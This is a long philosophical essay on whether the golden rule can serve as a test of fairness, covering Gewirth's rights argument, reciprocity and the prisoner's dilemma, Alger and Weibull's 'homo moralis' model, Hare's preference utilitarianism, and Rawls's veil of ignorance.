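Relying on anyone's wishes may be a mistake. According to Duxbury, defenders of the golden rule as a principle of fairness have mainly detached it from the desires of both the actor and the recipient. Otherwise, he says, it reduces to the idea that people are entitled to impose on others any preference they would happily have others impose on them (the unworldly debtor reasons this way).

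Duxbury considers R. M. Hare's the most successful of these attempts. Hare holds that someone who makes a moral judgement prescribes the same thing for every relevantly similar case, including those in which she is on the receiving end. The debtor then can't consider only his own feelings about $100. He has to prescribe that anyone in his position may leave a debt unpaid, whoever the creditor is. Most debtors would hesitate to prescribe that, but a sufficiently unworldly one might not.

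Duxbury accepts that Hare's version is open to criticisms that become obvious when people apply it to euthanasia and abortion. He prefers an interpretation by natural law philosophers, who hold that some things are good for human beings whether or not anyone wants them. On this interpretation, doing to others as one would have them do necessarily means doing good to them. The masochist can no longer appeal to what he enjoys, and the debtor would have to show that going unpaid is good for his creditor.

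This repair deals with flawed desires and with harmless but irrelevant ones. But it requires an account of what is good for people, and those who disagree about abortion are unlikely to agree on one.

Gould found older repairs of the same kind. In the early eighteenth century, Samuel Clarke restated the rule in terms of what a person "rightly" judges reasonable, and Gould takes "rightly" to mean with sound reason and for the public good. In 1958 the philosopher C. Baylis suggested acting for the greatest possible good of everyone concerned. Haeckel defined what is right by evolutionary survival. These three versions would give different verdicts in many cases, quite possibly including the debtor's, if he could do more good with the $100 than his creditor could.

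### Rights in place of wishes

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth hoped to derive a moral principle without assuming any account of the good. In *Reason and Morality* he replaced wishes with rights that, he argued, every agent has to claim simply because she acts. These generic rights are rights to freedom and well-being, which a person needs to achieve any purpose. His Principle of Generic Consistency requires people to respect the generic rights of their recipients as well as their own.

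The argument starts with someone who acts on purpose, such as by going out to buy bread. She must regard her purpose as good, at least for her. She could not pursue this or any other purpose without freedom and well-being, so she must regard them as necessary goods. According to Gewirth, she must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to interfere with them. In the summary of the argument that Toddington quotes, the fact that she is a prospective agent is a sufficient reason for her claim. That reason is equally good for every other agent, so she must accept that they have the same rights.

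Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, proved the principle in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. To make the argument valid, they had to add at least three premises, including the premise that whatever an agent necessarily regards as good ought to come about.

The computer check shows that Gewirth's conclusion follows from the expanded premises, but people can still reject one of them. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) notes that critics have given much attention to the agent's move from prudential claims to moral ones. The woman buying bread certainly needs others not to lock her up, but it is less clear why she must think they ought not to, in a sense that gives them a reason to leave her alone.

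If Gewirth's argument works, the masochist's pleasures and the debtor's indifference to money are irrelevant, since the recipient's rights don't depend on either. But rights to freedom and well-being are very general. They don't obviously include a right to be repaid $100, and prison deprives the criminal of his freedom, so Gewirth would need further arguments about property and punishment. The weekend shift hardly threatens anyone's capacity to act, so it may fall outside the principle. The principle also makes role reversal unnecessary, because the recipient has these rights whether or not the actor would accept the act in the recipient's place.

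### Does the rule presuppose justice?

Each of these repairs relies on some judgement about what people owe one another or what is good for them. Archbishop Whately, whom Tapper quotes with approval, would have expected this, because he thought people need some notion of justice before they can apply the rule properly. For example, the judge tells the criminal that she would accept prison if she were guilty. Her answer helps only if guilt makes a difference to what a court may do to someone, and she did not learn that it does by imagining herself in the criminal's place.

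Singer replied that holding everybody to one standard is a fundamental requirement of justice, and that a person who applies a standard to others has no moral grounds to complain if they apply it to him. He admitted that the rule does not fully determine what the standards should be, but he thought it helps to determine them, and that "it is not necessary that it do everything". Tapper answers that, as far as he can see, it does not help at all.

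Gould is nearly as sceptical. He thinks the rule provides an attitude for approaching moral problems, and that people take their definitions of "right" and "good" from the society around them. As evidence, he cites three Christian churches in one city in the American South, all presumably committed to the golden rule. One held that racial segregation was ethical, one that it was unethical, and one that it was neither.

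The three churches are weaker evidence than they look, because people can profess the rule without applying it correctly. Philosophy Now retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a white racist who bans non-white guests from his hotel. He justifies this by saying he would accept non-white owners keeping whites out of theirs. But he has imagined only an occasional inconvenience. To put himself in the position of the people he bans, he has to imagine either being black where most hotels turn him away, or living where black people own most of the hotels and exclude whites. Gould does not report whether the members of the church that approved of segregation had imagined anything like this.

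If the hotel owner properly imagines being turned away, he may no longer believe that owners should be free to refuse whomever they like. In that case the rule has helped determine his standards, as Singer claimed, and Tapper is wrong to say that it does nothing. The owner started with a notion of justice, as Whately said he must, and found that he couldn't accept it as the person turned away. But he may still believe that owners should have this freedom. If so, role reversal won't change his mind, and anyone who wants to change it will have to argue with him about justice directly.

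### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Suppose the law requires five years in prison for a certain burglary, and either of two judges could hear the case. The first would accept the same sentence if she committed the same crime. The second, the tender-hearted judge, would not accept it but would impose it anyway. The sentence therefore passes the golden-rule test if the first judge imposes it and fails if the second does. Yet it is surely just as fair, or as unfair, in both cases. If it is fair, an act can be fair without passing the test, and if it is unfair, an act can pass without being fair. Either way, passing cannot be both necessary and sufficient for fairness.

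Passing the test is neither sufficient nor necessary for fairness. The debtor passes even though he is unfair to his creditor, and the doctor treats her patient fairly but fails. A more general description of the act would reverse the verdict in both cases, but only someone who already knew the right verdict could be sure of choosing that description.

An actor who fails the test but maintains that her act is fair has to explain why she would not accept it herself. Some explanations are good. The doctor, for example, can say that her unwillingness comes from a religion her patient does not share. The couple in the Grimm story had no explanation to give when they saw the wooden bowl.

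## How does the test differ from reciprocity?

People often defend an act they would hate to undergo by saying the other person did it first. For example, a manager might give a colleague the weekend shift because he refused to cover for her last month. She is appealing to reciprocity, a norm that requires people to repay help and allows them to answer harm with coldness or retaliation.

Many writers call the golden rule an "ethic of reciprocity". Tapper finds this curious and cites several of them, including J. O. Hertzler, who in 1934 described the positive form as "a complete and indiscriminate principle of reciprocity". The name fits in that the actor imagines trading places with the recipient, but reciprocity responds to something the other person has really done. If the colleague is new and has never helped or harmed the manager, the manager has nothing to return. She can still ask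 whether she would accept the shift in his place.

In *Role-Reversal Consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Ju and Li (2018) separated the golden-rule test from reciprocity in the laboratory. Subjects played both sides of a bargaining game but faced different people each time, so nobody could repay a partner for an earlier round.

### Flanders and Simpson

Tapper's main complaint about the golden rule is that it ignores how people respond to being helped. Tapper imagines two neighbours, Flanders and Simpson. Flanders lives by the rule and helps Simpson whenever he can, while Simpson enjoys the help and never gives any back. According to Tapper, the rule still requires Flanders to keep helping. Common sense would let him keep his distance and help people who appreciate it. In an ethic of reciprocity, too, someone who defaults on an arrangement releases the other party from it.

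Tapper thinks defenders of the rule face a problem whether or not it requires Flanders to keep helping Simpson. If it does, the rule rewards bad neighbours, and if Simpson is nasty enough, Flanders will be abetting evil. If Flanders may stop, he needs a second rule to tell him who deserves his help, and that would be a principle of justice.

Gensler lets people refuse a request if they would accept a refusal in similar circumstances. Tapper replies that this deals with unreasonable requests, not with failure to reciprocate. But it can deal with both if the circumstances include Simpson's record of borrowing without lending, as the same-situation clause requires. Flanders then has to imagine being a man who has borrowed his neighbour's tools for years and never lent him anything, and ask whether he is willing now for the neighbour to refuse him in that situation. Most people would be, so Flanders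 may stop lending to Simpson.

Tapper is therefore right about the literal rule but wrong about the version with the clause. His point about justice is harder to answer, for the reason Whately gave. The test lets Flanders stop helping Simpson only if Flanders already thinks that freeloading justifies it. Like the tender-hearted judge, a very forgiving Flanders would fail the test if he stopped helping, whereas reciprocity would let him stop whatever his feelings.

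The test applies to Simpson too. He accepts help but refuses to give it, which is unfair if he would object to a neighbour who treated him that way. This doesn't do much to help Flanders, who, as Tapper says, can't rely on Simpson to follow the rule.

### Who can be exploited?

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose they score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

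A player who follows the positive golden rule literally always cooperates, because she always wants the other player to cooperate. A player who follows tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The simplest self-interested policy is to defect every time.

If the game has only one round, tit-for-tat is the same as unconditional cooperation, because there is no earlier move to copy. Both policies score 0 against a defector, who scores 5. Over ten rounds the results are very different:

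| Player's policy | Total against an unconditional cooperator | Total against tit-for-tat | Total against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

The unconditional cooperator is in Flanders's position. A defector scores 50 against him and has no selfish reason to change. Against tit-for-tat, a defector gains only in the first round. A more calculating egoist would cooperate with a tit-for-tat player, because ten rounds of cooperation are worth 30 points and ten of defection only 14. (If she knew which round was the last, she could defect in that one and score 32.)

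*The Possibility of Evolution and Morality* attributes to Derek Parfit the view that the golden rule, as usually worded, prescribes unconditional altruism. It then cites an argument by Herbert Gintis and colleagues that evolution favours "strong reciprocity" over such altruism. Strong reciprocators help only people they believe follow the norms of cooperation, which keeps others from taking advantage of them.

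The golden-rule test does not require unconditional cooperation. A player can follow tit-for-tat and pass, provided she would accept others defecting against her after she has defected against them. The test may even be too permissive, because someone who treats the game like chess, and would not complain if others defected against her, can defect in the first round and still pass.

### A formula for partly moral players

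Most people are neither as selfish as the constant defector nor as obliging as Flanders. The economists Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, model a person in between, who gives some weight to her actual payoff and some to the payoff she would get if the other player acted as she does. She chooses the act with the highest value of

U(x,y) = (1 − k)·π(x,y) + k·π(x,x)

The symbols have the following meanings:

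- x is what she does, and y is what the other player does.
- π(x,y) is the payoff to someone who does x when the other player does y. In the game above, cooperating with a defector gives π(C,D) = 0.
- π(x,x) is her payoff if both players do x.
- k is a number from 0 to 1, which Alger and Weibull call her degree of morality.
- U(x,y) is the overall value she puts on doing x when the other player does y.

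If k is 0, she is purely selfish. If k is 1, she considers only what would happen if both players did the same thing. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, stress that k is "a preference parameter, not a belief". It doesn't measure how likely she thinks the other player is to copy her, and she knows that her choice won't change anyone else's.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula gives these values:

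| Other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is a best reply when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3(1 − k) + 3k = 3 | 5(1 − k) + 1k = 5 − 4k | k ≥ 1/2 |
| Defects | 0(1 − k) + 3k = 3k | 1(1 − k) + 1k = 1 | k ≥ 1/3 |

It takes less morality to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. A player with k = 0.4 values cooperating with a defector at 1.2 and defecting at 1, so she cooperates. Against a cooperator she values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 3.4, so she defects. She does the opposite of tit-for-tat because defecting gains her 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, while the imagined loss from both players defecting is 2 points in either case.

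Once k reaches 1/2, she cooperates with everyone, and a defector can exploit her as easily as he exploits Flanders. The moral part of the formula, π(x,x), does not depend on what the other player does, so it does not include reciprocity.

These thresholds assume that each player either cooperates or defects. Alger and Weibull also allow players to randomize, for example by cooperating two times in three. By their formula, two players with the same k and these payoffs always defect if k is 1/4 or less, always cooperate if k is 2/3 or more, and in between cooperate with a probability that rises with k.

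### Trading places or acting alike

Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite Alger and Weibull's model as work on the golden rule, but the model is closer to Kant's universal law, the principle that people should act only on maxims they could will everyone to follow. Suppose a player defects against a cooperator. If she applies the golden rule, she imagines their roles reversed, so she cooperates while he defects, and she scores 0. If she applies Kant's universal law, she imagines that he acts as she does, so both defect and she scores 1.

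Bergstrom (2009), in *Ethics, Evolution, and Games Among Family and Neighbors*, distinguishes four versions of the golden rule by what each tells a person to maximize. In Alger and Weibull's notation, they are:

| Version | What the person maximizes by choosing x |
|---|---|
| Love thy neighbour | π(x,y) + π(y,x), the sum of both payoffs |
| Do unto others | π(y,x), the neighbour's payoff |
| Negative form | π(x,y), her own payoff, using only acts that leave the neighbour no worse off than a harmless act would |
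| Kantian | π(x,x), her own payoff if the neighbour does the same |

When k is 1, Alger and Weibull's formula is the same as the Kantian version. Under both the Kantian and do-unto-others versions, a player should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so this game does not distinguish the two.

Bergstrom distinguishes these versions of the golden rule with a game about Christmas presents. Two friends who drink cheap scotch are each deciding whether to buy the other an $80 bottle that each values at only $60. Under the do-unto-others version, both buy the bottle because each would rather receive one than not, and both end up $20 worse off. A Kantian compares both giving with neither giving, and decides not to buy. Under the love-thy-neighbour version, neither should buy, because the bottle costs the giver more than it benefits the friend. The negative version doesn't require the gift, because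 not receiving it harms nobody.

In another of his games, a coin toss gives one neighbour $100 and the other $20, and each may give money away. Someone who follows the Kantian or the love-thy-neighbour version gives $40 if she wins, which leaves both with $60. If both players follow the do-unto-others version, each gives away everything, so the loser of the toss ends up with the $100. Under the negative version, nobody has to give anything.

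Like the do-unto-others version, the golden-rule test judges an act from the recipient's side, but the act only has to be one the actor would accept in that position, not the most beneficial one possible. A friend who would love the scotch but wouldn't mind going without it can keep her $80. The winner of the coin toss can keep her $100 if she would accept the same decision if she had lost.

Two people acting alike is awkward to imagine when they have different powers. The manager's colleague cannot assign her a shift in return, so she can't simply imagine both of them doing it. Alger and Weibull handle unequal positions by assuming that each player is assigned a position at random and chooses in advance what to do in either one. Role reversal doesn't need this assumption, because the manager only has to imagine being the colleague.

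The Kantian version has an advantage when an act does a tiny amount of harm to a great many people. In Fosgerau and Weibull's model, a shopper considers buying a product whose environmental cost falls equally on the whole population. She will hardly object when she imagines being any one of the others, because that person loses only a fraction of a cent. But if she imagines others following the same buying rule, the harm is no longer negligible. Leaving taxes aside, she buys in a large population only if the product is worth more to her than its price by at least k times the environmental cost. For example, if k is above 1/4, she won't buy a product that does $20 of damage and is worth $5 more to her than its price.

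### When moral preferences survive

Alger and Weibull find that whether evolution eliminates unselfish players depends on who meets whom, even though selfish players do better in any single prisoner's dilemma. In their model, people inherit or learn their preferences and cannot see anyone else's, and preferences that earn higher payoffs spread. The stable value of k equals the "index of assortativity", which for a rare type is essentially the chance of meeting another of the same type.

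Suppose that almost everyone does y and a few newcomers do x. If half of the newcomers' encounters are with each other, their average payoff is ½π(x,y) + ½π(x,x), which is Alger and Weibull's formula with k = 1/2. If residents already choose the act that maximizes this formula, newcomers can't do better with a different one. If people meet entirely at random, rare newcomers almost never meet each other, so k is 0 and selfishness is stable.

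Relatives are the clearest case of non-random meeting. Bergstrom describes a formula that biologists use for games between relatives. It has the same form, but k is replaced by the chance that a relative shares a rare gene, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. Alger and Weibull obtain the same figures for inherited preferences and extend the argument to business partners who learned their values at the same school.

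The result is less general than it first appeared. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the theorem and a way to repair it, but also shows that the theorem fails if players can reach equilibria in which they randomize. In that case, any stable preference produces the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, which values the other person's actual payoff. *Evolutionary Stability of Kantian Optimization* finds that Kantian players have an advantage over selfish ones only if they can identify whom they are playing against. Otherwise, selection favours the selfish players.

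## Can imagining the other's place settle a conflict of preferences?

In Bergstrom's games, a player who loves her neighbour as herself adds up both players' payoffs and chooses the act with the higher total. The golden-rule test doesn't add payoffs, so the tender-hearted judge could approve neither jailing the burglar nor freeing him.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) came to think that role reversal could settle conflicts like hers. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he used it only to rule out certain moral judgements. But in *Moral Thinking* (1981) he argued that anyone who fully imagines each person's place, and then makes a moral judgement, will favour whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. This view is known as preference utilitarianism.

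### The creditor who is also a debtor

In Hare's example from 1963, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to jail debtors who do not pay. B is thinking of jailing A. If he simply decides to do it, there may be nothing to say to him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*. But if he says that he *ought* to do it, he has to accept a series of further statements:

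1. I ought to put A in prison because he will not pay me.
2. Anyone in my position ought to put a debtor who will not pay in prison.
3. C ought to put me in prison.
4. Let C put me in prison.

The move from 1 to 2 relies on universalizability. The move from 3 to 4 relies on what Hare calls prescriptivity, the idea that a moral judgement tells people what to do, so nobody can sincerely accept it while rejecting the instruction. Because B doesn't want to go to prison, he cannot sincerely say "Let C put me in prison", and he has to give up the first statement.

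The argument doesn't depend on B's fear of C. It works just as well if B has no debts and only imagines having them. Lemasters notes in *Hare on Universalizability* that Hare asks B "What do you say?" about a case in which B is the debtor, not "What would you say?" if he were. Gensler uses "now" for the same purpose.

B can try to escape the test by pointing to a difference between A's case and his own. The philosopher Don Locke objected that logic sets no limit on such differences. Someone named Nimrod Q. Poindexter could hold that people with that name ought to rule, and his principle would apply to everyone who had it. But Hare lets Nimrod count his name as relevant only if he would still count it when someone else had it. So Nimrod has to ask whether he would accept being someone called Obadiah and being ruled by another man because that man was called Nimrod.

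B could avoid the argument more easily by no longer saying "ought". He could say instead that jailing A is morally indifferent, and Hare concedes that the argument would not then apply to him. This is a serious gap in a test of fairness, since a creditor who jails someone usually claims a right to do it, not a duty. Gensler's theorem starts from the belief that an act is all right, so it applies to this creditor too.

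### From a veto to a sum

B's dread of prison decides the matter however badly he needs his money. In *Moral Thinking*, Hare wanted the strength of each person's preference to count. He kept his two earlier premises and added a third:

- **Universalizability.** A moral judgement about one case commits a person to the same judgement about every case with the same general features, whoever occupies which place.
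- **Prescriptivity.** To accept a moral judgement is to want people to act on it.
- **Conditional reflection.** If I fully know what I would prefer in an imagined case, I must now have a preference about that case, in the same direction and equally strong.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard coined the term "conditional reflection". Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, stresses that a preference acquired this way is an actual desire about a hypothetical case. Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, a Cambridge thesis defending Hare, expresses the principle as a step from p > pref(x) to pref(p > x). If p is "I am in your place" and x is "someone helps me", the step goes from "if I were in your place, I would want help" to "I want someone to help me if I am in your place".

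Hare illustrates the method with a motorist who wants to move somebody's bicycle so that he can park. If the bicycle were his own, he would weigh the bother of moving it against the bother of not parking, and do whatever he wanted more. Hare thinks the motorist can decide the same way when the bicycle is someone else's, because imagining being the cyclist gives him the cyclist's preference as well as his own. The conflict between the two people is then one he can settle as a conflict among his own preferences.

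Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, adds a third person. A university teacher has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, without fixing a time. The department secretary phones him at home to say that they are waiting. It is a beautiful day and he would much rather cycle in than drive, but the students would prefer him to come as soon as possible. Suppose that his wish to cycle has a strength of 6, John's preference against it 4 and Mary's 3. (This assumes that one scale can measure all three, which Hare more or less takes for granted.) By conditional reflection, the teacher comes to have three preferences of his own:

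| Situation | Whose place he occupies | His preference about the teacher cycling |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | His own | +6 |
| Imagined | John's | −4 |
| Imagined | Mary's | −3 |

He then balances them as he would any conflicting wishes. The total is 6 − 4 − 3 = −1, so on balance he prefers that the teacher not cycle, and he concludes that he ought to drive. A utilitarian who added up the three people's preferences would get the same answer.

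### Does knowing a preference mean acquiring one?

Hare began with pain. He thought that nobody can fully grasp what it would be like to suffer in some situation without now wanting to avoid the suffering if they were in it. This is plausible, and it doesn't require the teacher to sympathize with John, only to care what would happen to himself in John's place.

The principle is much less plausible for preferences in general. Elstein gives the example of a heroin addict. As with the addict who wanted stolen pills, Gensler's present-attitude clause lets me say no now to a drug I would crave, whereas conditional reflection makes my answer depend on the craving. False beliefs cause similar trouble. Someone who wrongly believed crisps were healthy would want to eat a lot of them, but I can know this without now wanting a lot of crisps for myself if I ever make the same mistake.

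Elstein therefore restricts the principle. Suppose I like chocolate ice cream best, and I imagine being someone who prefers strawberry but has mixed up the tubs. He would ask for the tub that actually contains chocolate, but I now want to get the strawberry in that case, because I adopt his interests and correct for his mistake. Likewise, if John is impatient only because he has misread a bus timetable, the teacher can reduce the 4.

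The restriction is sensible, but it requires the actor to judge when someone else is mistaken. The doctor whose religion forbids blood transfusions thinks her patient is wrong about what God allows. If she may correct his preference, she will again be unwilling to have the transfusion in his place. Unrestricted conditional reflection would resolve the case of the unworldly debtor, because he would have to want the $100 as much as his creditor does. Under Elstein's version, he can say that his creditor is wrong to care so much about money. Elstein requires a positive reason for discounting a preference, beyond the fact that the actor doesn't share it, but the doctor and the debtor both believe they have one.

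In *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, Daskal (2019) also keeps only a restricted version of the argument. It sometimes requires the actor to give people's interests more weight than those people do themselves, for example if their upbringing has taught them to think little of their own worth. In Daskal's view, the argument puts important constraints on moral judgements but does not lead to utilitarianism without other premises.

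Rabinowicz suggests that conditional reflection may be better understood as a requirement of rationality than, as Hare saw it, as part of the meaning of "I". It would then describe people who are well integrated and confident in their own preferences. A teacher who regards impatience as a fault in anyone, including himself, might not fit that description, and it is hard to see what logical error he would be making.

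### Three preferences about three situations

Suppose that the teacher acquires all three preferences. The philosophers G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson noticed that they don't conflict. A person can want to carry an umbrella if it rains and leave it at home if it doesn't, without having to weigh one wish against the other. In the same way, the teacher wants to cycle as things are, and wants the teacher to drive if he himself is John or Mary. Since he is neither of them, cycling gives him what he wants in the actual case and frustrates no wish about the imagined ones. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem.

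Universalizability is part of the answer because a moral judgement must prescribe the same act in all three situations. Hare's procedure is to take one preference, extend it to the other situations and check whether it is stronger than the opposing preference in each. This works with two people. If only John were waiting, the teacher's preference of 6 would outweigh John's 4, and the teacher could rightly cycle. The procedure fails when both students are waiting. The teacher's 6 outweighs the 4 when he imagines being John and the 3 when he imagines being Mary, but he never compares it with their combined 7, so he cycles even though the total is against it.

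Elstein points out that the procedure can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the teacher and Mary each wanted John to cycle with a strength of 6, and John opposed it with a strength of 7. The total would favour cycling by 5. But when the teacher imagined being John, he would weigh only his own 6 against John's 7, and could not say that John ought to cycle.

Persson has the teacher pretend not to know which of the three people he is and treat each possibility as equally likely. The average of the three strengths is −1/3, so he drives. The economist John Harsanyi had used the same device, but Hare wanted an argument without make-believe. Rabinowicz agrees with Hare, on the principle "pretence in, pretence out".

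Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg had proposed a different solution in 1996. The teacher begins with the preferences (+6, −4, −3) and needs a uniform set (x, x, x), because he has to prescribe the same thing whoever he is. He should change his preferences as little as possible, just as people should not revise their beliefs more than new evidence requires. If we treat the two sets as points in space, the ordinary distance between them is

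√[(6 − x)² + (−4 − x)² + (−3 − x)²]

The distance is smallest when x is the average of the three numbers, −1/3, which again means driving. But there are other ways of measuring distance, and they do not all agree:

| What the teacher minimizes | Value of x | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Euclidean) distance | −1/3 | Drive |
| The sum of the three changes | −3 | Drive |
| The largest single change | +1 | Cycle |

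Minimizing the sum of the changes gives the utilitarian verdict here only by luck. With three people, it always selects the middle number, which is in effect majority rule, so x would stay at −3 even if the teacher's wish to cycle had a strength of 60. The argument therefore leads to utilitarianism only with Euclidean distance, and Rabinowicz admits he finds this puzzling. Euclidean distance gives extra weight to large changes, as if it were unfair for one person's preference to move much further than another's, but utilitarians care about the total loss, not how evenly people share it.

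Elstein suggested another solution, which Rabinowicz considers closer to Hare's intentions. The teacher applies universalizability to each preference separately, before reaching any overall judgement. When he imagines being John, he is averse to the teacher cycling, and this aversion becomes a moral reason against cycling in every situation, including the actual one. The aversion he has when he imagines being Mary becomes a second reason against it, and his own wish to cycle becomes a reason in favour. All three reasons now concern today's journey, so they conflict, and they add up to −1.

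Rabinowicz asks what entitles the teacher to universalize preferences that are not yet moral judgements. Elstein replies that counting something as a moral reason already involves universalizing it. This is fairly convincing, since a teacher who thinks his own wish to cycle is a moral reason can hardly deny that John's wish is one too. But the teacher could deny that preferences are the only reasons. T. M. Scanlon made this objection to Hare, and Elstein answers that Scanlon has to explain where any other reasons would come from.

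People who argue about fairness usually have other reasons in mind. Suppose one member of the manager's team minds weekend work slightly less than the rest. Summing preferences would give him every weekend shift until he minded as much as they did. He could reasonably complain that he had worked the last five, but under Hare's method this would matter only if it changed how strongly he or his colleagues felt.

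### The consistent fanatic

B might reply that debtors deserve prison and that he would go himself for the sake of the principle. Hare calls such a person a fanatic. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) describes the most extreme case, a Nazi so committed to his cause that he prescribes his own extermination if he turned out to be a Jew.

Some people who talk this way have imagined the wrong thing. A Nazi who imagines discovering that he has a Jewish grandmother is still imagining himself with Nazi beliefs. Like the hotel owner in Parfit's story, he has to imagine the life of the people he mistreats, in this case the life of a Jew who loathes the Nazi cause and wants to live. Hare expected that very few would then accept their own deaths, but in 1963 he allowed that some might. *Toleration and Fanaticism* (Hare, 1963) presented a liberal's case against fanatical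 fascism that was also meant to show the limits of moral reasoning.

In *Moral Thinking*, Hare tried to remove this exception. According to his principle of conditional reflection, a Nazi who fully knows how much a Jew wants to live must now want, just as strongly, to live if he is in that position. The Nazi's ideal is only another preference, and it must be weighed against the preferences of everyone he means to kill. Elstein assumes that each person's preferences, taken as a whole, are as strong as anyone else's. A victim's wish to live will be among her strongest preferences, so even if a Nazi cared only about his ideal, that preference could hardly outweigh the preferences of more than one victim.

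The combined preferences of millions of Nazis might still outweigh those of their victims. Elstein blocks this by excluding "external" preferences, which are about the world at large and not about the person's own life. I may know that I would want Venice to survive if I cared about it, but knowing this doesn't require me to want it to survive in that imagined case. Likewise, a Nazi who imagines being another Nazi doesn't acquire a second wish for a world without Jews, so he counts only his own.

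The fanatic still has his own preferences, which he doesn't need to imagine being anyone else to have. Hare acknowledged this in 1988, discussing a man who wants homosexuals imprisoned and would accept prison if he were homosexual. If the preference is strong enough, Hare wrote, "we cannot argue with him". Elstein thinks we can, because the fanatic knows that other people are justified in ignoring his ideal when they reason morally, so he should ask why he is entitled to count it himself. If he answers that the ideal is correct, he is no longer offering it as a preference, and he owes everyone an argument for it.

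The ban on external preferences is a good reply to someone who wants his ideal to count just because he holds it. It works less well against cruelty that people enjoy, because the pleasure of watching a man suffer belongs to the spectator's own life and so isn't excluded. Elstein hopes that most sadists would be better off cured, so that their wishes would drop out, but accepts that there are no good grounds for excluding the wishes of an incurable one. If enough incurable sadists were watching, the total of preferences could favour hurting their victim, and it would be very odd to call that fair.

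### Would it still be me?

The teacher has to imagine having John's body, memories, character and desires. It is not obvious why the person he imagines would then still be the teacher and not simply John. Locke raised this difficulty about asking a white South African under apartheid to imagine being black. He thought one person cannot become another, even hypothetically.

Flores aimed his Malkovich argument at Gensler and the motivational speaker John Maxwell, but it is more damaging to Hare. The argument rests on a principle usually credited to Bishop Butler, that each thing is what it is and not another thing. It follows that nobody could have all of another person's experiences and still be himself. Gensler asks for only the traits that might be relevant, but Hare needs them all. If the teacher leaves out John's impatience, the 4 disappears, and if he leaves out anything else, he can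 claim it as a relevant difference between the two cases.

Hare's answer depends on how he understood the word "I". He held that it implies nothing about what sort of thing the speaker is, so anyone can say "I might be Napoleon". He thought a world in which he was Napoleon would be a different world, though it would have all the same general features. He even allowed that he could imagine being a stove or a mountain, and thought this would be pointless only because he couldn't care what happened to him if he were one. He also thought "I" is partly prescriptive, because to think of someone as "I" is already to side with that person's preferences. He therefore took conditional reflection to be true by definition.

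The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the good objection that if my being Napoleon were a possible situation like any other, logic could not dictate my attitude to it. I could hope that he would lose at Waterloo even in the case where I was him. The entry also suggests a more modest exercise, imagining what it was like to be Napoleon without supposing that I am him. That might make me less pleased about his defeat, but it would not oblige me to want his victory as much as he did.

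The philosopher Zeno Vendler rejected the idea of a second world. He held that when the teacher imagines being John, he is thinking of the same morning and journey from John's point of view. This would solve the No-Conflict Problem, because all three preferences would be about one situation. But Rabinowicz points out that this view undermines conditional reflection. The teacher was supposed to adopt the wishes he would have in John's place because they would be his own. If he is only imagining John's point of view, they are John's wishes, and concern for himself gives him no reason to adopt them.

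Elstein replies that people's concern for themselves is always tied to a point of view and not just to a state of the world, so Hare can accept Vendler's account and still keep conditional reflection. But this reply doesn't explain why the teacher's concern for himself should extend to a point of view that he knows belongs to somebody else.

The 1963 argument is much less vulnerable to this difficulty. As Lemasters replies to Locke, it does not require anyone to see the world through another person's eyes. B has to decide what he is willing to prescribe for any debtor in A's circumstances, including himself if he were one, and he can imagine himself in a cell without having to imagine being A.

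## How is the test related to Rawls's veil of ignorance?

When B asks what he is willing to prescribe for debtors, he knows that he is currently the creditor. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) thought that people choosing principles for a whole society should not have this kind of knowledge. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined them choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own class, race, sex, wealth, talents or religion. They don't know their own psychological dispositions either, as *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* points out, but they do know general facts about economics and human behaviour. Rawls called this situation the original position.

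Each person in the original position wants to do as well as possible for herself. Rawls measured this in "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful to her whatever she turns out to want from life. Since nobody can bend the principles in her own favour, he argued that the ones they agree on will be just. He expected them to choose two:

1. Everyone has an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that all can share.
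2. Social and economic inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, and must go with positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

The first principle takes priority over the second. Most of the argument has been about the difference principle, the part of the second principle that concerns the least advantaged.

### Knowing who you are

When the manager applies the golden-rule test, she knows that she is the manager, and she needs honesty to keep this from biasing her answer. Behind the veil she wouldn't know her position, so she would need only prudence. Even a selfish person would look carefully at how a rule treats the colleague with two small children if he might turn out to be that colleague. But real people can't forget who they are, so a manager who uses the veil as a thought experiment needs as much honesty as she does for the golden-rule test.

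The veil also hides from people attitudes that the golden-rule test leaves in place. The doctor who objects to transfusions wouldn't know her religion, and would presumably want a rule that lets patients decide for themselves. The unworldly debtor wouldn't know that he was unworldly. He would probably choose a rule that debtors must pay, because a creditor who doesn't care about money can always forgive the debt. The two judges who disagreed about accepting five years in prison would have to agree, since neither would know which of them was tender-hearted. This is an advantage for anyone who wants a criterion that gives everybody the same verdict.

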